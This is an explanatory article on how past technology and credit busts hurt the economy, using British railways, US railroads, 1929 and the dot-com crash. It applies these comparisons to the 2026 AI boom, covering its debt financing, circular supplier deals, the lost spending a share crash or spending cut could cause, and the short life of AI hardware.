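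Railway companies made the crisis worse by calling for money from shareholders when cash was already scarce. But they were also paying about 257,000 construction workers in May 1847, roughly 4% of Britain's working men. By 1850 they employed only about 59,000. The largest loss of railway jobs therefore came after the panic, as companies finished their lines or abandoned them.

The American slump after 1873 is harder to measure. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts 65 months of contraction, the longest in its records. About 100 banks failed in the panic. The economist J. R. Vernon estimates that unemployment rose from about 4% in 1873 to 8% in 1878. But total output seems to have grown over the decade.

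Falling prices account for much of this contradiction. The United States was preparing to tie the dollar to gold again, which it did in 1879, and wholesale prices fell by about a third in those six years. A railroad that cut its charges by a third had to carry 50% more traffic to pay the same interest on its bonds. The railroad bust set off the panic, but the return to gold made the debts it left harder to repay for years afterwards.

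American output fell by 26% between 1929 and 1933, unemployment reached about 25%, and some 9,000 banks failed. The amount of money in the economy shrank by about a third as banks closed, and in October 1931 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to defend the dollar's link to gold. Overpriced shares in radio and electricity companies cannot explain an economic collapse on that scale, and no large New York bank failed in the 1929 crash itself.

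After the dot-com crash, by contrast, output fell by less than 1%, and the recession lasted only eight months. Employment took longer to recover. It fell until August 2003, by a total of about 2.7 million jobs, or 2%.

| Bust | Output and jobs | Bank failures | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | About 200,000 construction jobs lost, 1847–1850 | Several | Poor harvests, loss of gold |
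| US railroads | Unemployment up from about 4% to 8%, 1873–1878 | About 100 in the panic | Falling prices, return to gold |
| US shares, 1929 | Output down 26% by 1933 | About 9,000 | Banking panics, monetary policy |
| US internet and telecom | Output down less than 1% in 2001 | 18 in 2001–2003 | Higher interest rates, the attacks of 11 September |

Four busts in two countries are too few to establish a trend, and output estimates for the nineteenth century are rough. The table also compares whole slumps, because nobody can say exactly how much of each one the technology bust caused.

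### Why 2001 was mild and 2008 was not

The American stock market lost roughly $7 trillion between March 2000 and October 2002, equal to nearly 70% of a year's GDP. Consumer spending nevertheless grew by about 2.5% after inflation in both 2001 and 2002. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, Congress cut taxes, and house prices kept rising.

The damage also depended on who owned the shares. Wealthy households held most of them and had usually not borrowed to buy them, so they could lose half their money without missing a loan payment. Investors in telecom bonds lost heavily, but the losses were spread across many funds and insurers, and few banks were in danger.

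Housing was different because families and banks had both borrowed. American households owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2007, over 70% of GDP. A family that had put down 10% lost all of it once the price fell by 10%, and a bank with $4 of its own capital for every $100 of assets could survive a loss of only 4%.

House prices fell by more than a quarter. Banks that had bought mortgages with short-term loans could not renew those loans, and they cut their own lending. Output fell by about 4%, unemployment reached 10%, and 465 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012.

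### How much worse does credit make a bust?

*When Credit Bites Back* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2011) covers over 200 recessions in 14 advanced countries between 1870 and 2008. Economies lost more output in recessions that came with a financial crisis than in other recessions. Both kinds of recession were deeper and had slower recoveries when lending had grown more during the preceding expansion.

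The same economists studied bubbles in 17 countries since 1870 in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015). They counted a bubble when share or house prices, after inflation, rose more than one standard deviation above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. A standard deviation measures how much prices normally vary around the trend. For each recession, they tracked output per person for five years and compared three groups: recessions without a bubble, those after a bubble with slow credit growth, and those after a bubble with fast credit growth. They also allowed for differences in earlier growth, inflation and interest rates.

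Share-price bubbles did little extra harm without a credit boom, but with one, output per person five years later was roughly 4% lower than after a recession without a bubble. For house-price bubbles with a credit boom, the gap was nearly 8%. If output per person would otherwise have reached $80,000, these losses would be about $3,200 and $6,400 a year.

The dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis both fit this pattern well. But the comparison cannot prove that credit caused the larger losses, because lending may grow fastest when people are most mistaken about the future. It also covers mainly bank loans, while AI companies have borrowed heavily from bond investors and private funds.

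Bank lending in advanced countries roughly doubled relative to GDP between 1980 and 2009, largely because people took out bigger mortgages. This is a reason to expect financial crises to do more harm than they once did, but it makes a technology bust more harmful only if the losses reach lenders.

### Who has lent money to the AI boom?

Until recently the largest AI builders paid for their data centres mostly out of profits, but they now borrow much more. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade (safer) credit ratings.

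The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts hyperscalers' share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *IMF全球金融稳定报告* (2026). Marc Seidner of the bond investor PIMCO says that most AI-related bonds are long-term and that they now compete with government bonds for buyers. He does not think they are the main reason governments' borrowing costs have risen.

The five hyperscalers can easily afford the interest on their debt so far. They paid nearly $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. At that rate they would pay about $24 billion a year, or about 3% of their planned capital spending. But investors have become more cautious. Since April, the extra interest they demand from hyperscalers has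 risen about 0.3 percentage points more than it has for investment-grade companies in general.

#### Private funds and leases

Some of the borrowing is much harder to see because it comes from private credit funds. These funds lend to companies directly instead of buying traded bonds, so outsiders cannot check what the loans are worth. The New Arab reported that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR all limited withdrawals from private credit funds in 2026. The IMF thought the wider effect could be contained.

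Funds managed by Blue Owl own most of Meta's Louisiana data centre, which Meta is leasing for an initial four years, with options to extend. Most of the construction debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. However, Meta has promised that if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay the owners up to the difference. Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for data centres had collapsed, which is also when it would owe the most under the guarantee.

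#### When suppliers pay their customers

Suppliers also fund their own customers. Lucent did this with loans in the 1990s, but now suppliers often buy shares in their customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals that IMF staff examined. Since 2023, AI companies have received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in these deals, and have promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return.

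Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which also borrows $20 billion and promises to buy $30 billion of chips. If the developer fails before buying any, the chipmaker loses its investment and the expected sales, and the lenders may lose their money too. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jason Wu of the IMF warned of a "triple whammy" from circular deals.

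The deals cannot pay for themselves. Even if the AI companies spent all of the $950 billion on their promised purchases, they would still need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. They also have to pay staff and interest, and OpenAI's sales had stopped growing by the autumn of 2026.

A supplier's investment in its customer may be legitimate, because the customer may have a real use for the chips and no other way to pay for them quickly. The equity in these deals also requires no fixed interest payments, unlike the bonds that ruined many American railroads in the 1870s.

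#### Could the losses reach banks?

The disclosed AI debts are still small compared with mortgages in 2007. The $650 billion of debt in the circular deals is about 2% of American GDP. If lenders recovered only 20% of it, as many bondholders did after the telecom bust, they would lose $520 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. In 2009 the IMF estimated losses on American loans and securities at $2.7 trillion, nearly 19% of GDP at the time. The comparison leaves out undisclosed AI loans, and companies may not have drawn some of the $650 billion yet.

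Officials have become more worried during 2026. In the spring the IMF wrote that the effect of an AI investment slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks. They also worried about direct-lending funds that had promised companies credit on demand, because many borrowers could draw on it at once in a squeeze, leaving the funds with less to lend to anyone else.

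In the IMF's severe stress test of the world's banks, banks holding 22% of all banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a broad economic shock, so it does not isolate the effect of an AI crash. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter lending, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned of a sharp reversal and a chain of defaults.

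Markets had a partial test in the autumn, when AI shares fell sharply. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found limited spillovers between markets and a resilient British financial system. But it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had warned that losses on lending could add to the damage from a fall in share prices. The Bank is also relaxing its capital rules, which could let British banks lend £175 billion more, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). If banks do lend more, they will have less capital to absorb losses for each pound lent.

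### How much spending would a share crash remove?

A fall in share prices can hurt the economy without any bank failing, because people who feel poorer spend less. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-ranking official, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash like the dot-com one would cost American households over $20 trillion. She estimated that it would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points.

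Her estimate of a $20 trillion loss in household wealth requires the whole stock market to halve, including companies that have little to do with AI. The S&P 500 fell by 49% between March 2000 and October 2002. A fall that size would cost households $20 trillion if they owned about $41 trillion of shares, and in mid-2025 they owned more than that, counting shares held through funds and pensions.

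To find the effect on spending, multiply the loss by the number of cents that people cut from their annual spending for each dollar of lost share wealth. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated 3.2 cents. They compared American counties where people owned many shares with counties where they owned few, and measured what happened to local jobs when the market moved. A $20 trillion loss would then reduce spending by:

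$20 trillion × 0.032 = $640 billion a year

That is 2% of the $31.5 trillion projected for American GDP in 2026, the same as Gopinath's estimate. The table applies the method to smaller and larger falls, assuming for simplicity that households own $50 trillion of shares.

| Fall in share prices | Lost wealth | Lost spending in a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market falls 12%, as the S&P 500 had by late November 2026 | $6.0 trillion | $192 billion | 0.6% |
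| Ten largest companies, 40% of the market, lose half their value | $10.0 trillion | $320 billion | 1.0% |
| Whole market falls 49%, as in 2000–2002 | $24.5 trillion | $784 billion | 2.5% |

These are the losses if prices stay down and nothing else changes. The same method would have predicted a drop in spending of about $224 billion, or 2.2% of GDP, after the dot-com crash, but lower interest rates, tax cuts and rising house prices more than made up for it. The losses are better read as the amount of demand that policy and other spending would have to replace.

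In Gopinath's comparison with 2000, a repeat of the crash would cost several times as much in dollars as the original. But her estimate for American households is about 70% of GDP, close to the share the whole market lost from 2000 to 2002. Foreigners and institutions bore part of that earlier loss, so American households would still fare somewhat worse this time.

Replacing the lost demand could be harder now. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that public debt is high, inflation has returned and borrowing is expensive, so governments have much less room to help than in the past. The Federal Reserve could cut rates quickly in 2001, but in early December 2026 investors expected it to raise them. A severe crash would probably lead it to cut them instead, since falling demand also lowers inflation, but continued high oil prices could limit the cuts.

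### What if AI spending halved?

American spending on AI and data centres will be about $640 billion in 2026. If it halved, foreign manufacturers would bear much of the $320 billion loss. Suppose servers and network equipment make up 65% of the spending, as at Alphabet, and 70% of the money for them goes abroad. The other 35% pays for buildings and power equipment, all assumed for simplicity to come from American suppliers.

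| | Cut in spending | Lost by foreign suppliers | Lost American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $208 billion | $146 billion | $62 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $112 billion | – | $112 billion |
| **Total** | **$320 billion** | **$146 billion** | **$174 billion** |

The direct loss is about 0.55% of GDP. Builders and engineers who lost their jobs would also spend less. If each dollar of lost output led to another 50 cents of losses elsewhere, the total would reach $262 billion, or 0.8% of GDP.

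The type of spending matters as much as the amount. If companies completed their buildings but bought $320 billion less equipment, the direct American loss would be only $96 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. Chip-exporting countries in Asia would suffer more. They depend heavily on the United States and China, which account for over three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

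Economic growth would slow even if AI spending levelled off rather than fell. Hyperscalers' capex rose by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in 2026. If 80% of the increase was in the United States, and 45% of that went on imports, it added about half a point to growth. That half point would disappear if spending stayed at the same level. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF's forecast of 2.3% American growth in 2027 already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, but not that it will collapse.

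Together, the two calculations give a rough estimate of the damage from a full bust. If the ten largest companies lost half their value and AI spending halved, the direct loss would be about 1.6% of GDP, enough to remove most of a year's growth. If the whole market halved as well, the loss would be about 3%, and the economy would shrink unless something replaced the demand. Both estimates are smaller than the 4% fall after 2007, but they don't include the effects of a banking crisis.

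### Why profitable builders make a difference

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses that do not depend on selling AI. In this respect they are safer than Jay Cooke's railroad or Global Crossing, which could pay their debts only if a new network succeeded. Amazon could halve its planned capex of about $220 billion and have about $110 billion more cash each year. Its shareholders might regret the money already spent, but its lenders would probably be safer.

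A profitable company can protect itself in a bust by stopping its spending, but this passes the loss to its suppliers, including chipmakers, builders and firms that rent out computing power. Those firms often have more debt and only one or two main customers, so Oracle and CoreWeave are more exposed than Microsoft. Developers such as OpenAI depend on investors continuing to provide money. The financial strength of the largest spenders makes a repeat of 2008 less likely, but it does little to protect the weaker companies around them.

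### What a bust leaves behind

A bust can leave the public with useful infrastructure even when investors lose their money. British trains still run through Victorian tunnels, and cheap leftover fibre helped make video streaming affordable. How much an AI bust would leave behind depends on how long the equipment lasts.

| Asset | Approximate useful life |
|---|---|
| Railway tunnels, cuttings and bridges | A century or more |
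| Victorian iron rails | 10 to 20 years, less on busy lines |
| Buried optical fibre | 25 years or more |
| Data-centre buildings | Up to 40 years |
| AI chips and servers | 4 to 6 years |

Even the railways included some short-lived assets, and AI has a larger share of them. Suppose a company builds a $100 data centre, spending $65 on chips and servers that last six years and $35 on buildings and power equipment that last 25 years on average. If each asset loses value evenly over its life, only $21 of the value remains after ten years. A $100 fibre line that lasts 25 years would still be worth $60, although telecom companies also bought many switches that soon became outdated.

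The short life of chips is a problem for companies that take on long-term debt to buy them. A company that sells a 20-year bond to buy chips will need to replace them about three times before it repays the bond. If AI turns out to be unprofitable, the company will owe interest for more than a decade after the original chips have stopped being useful.

In a glut, universities and small companies could rent chips cheaply, as internet firms once rented spare fibre, but the chips would be useful for about five years, compared with 25 for fibre. Data centres' electricity connections might matter more in the long run. New connections take so long to get that a bankrupt data centre with a working one would be worth buying even if all its chips were obsolete.
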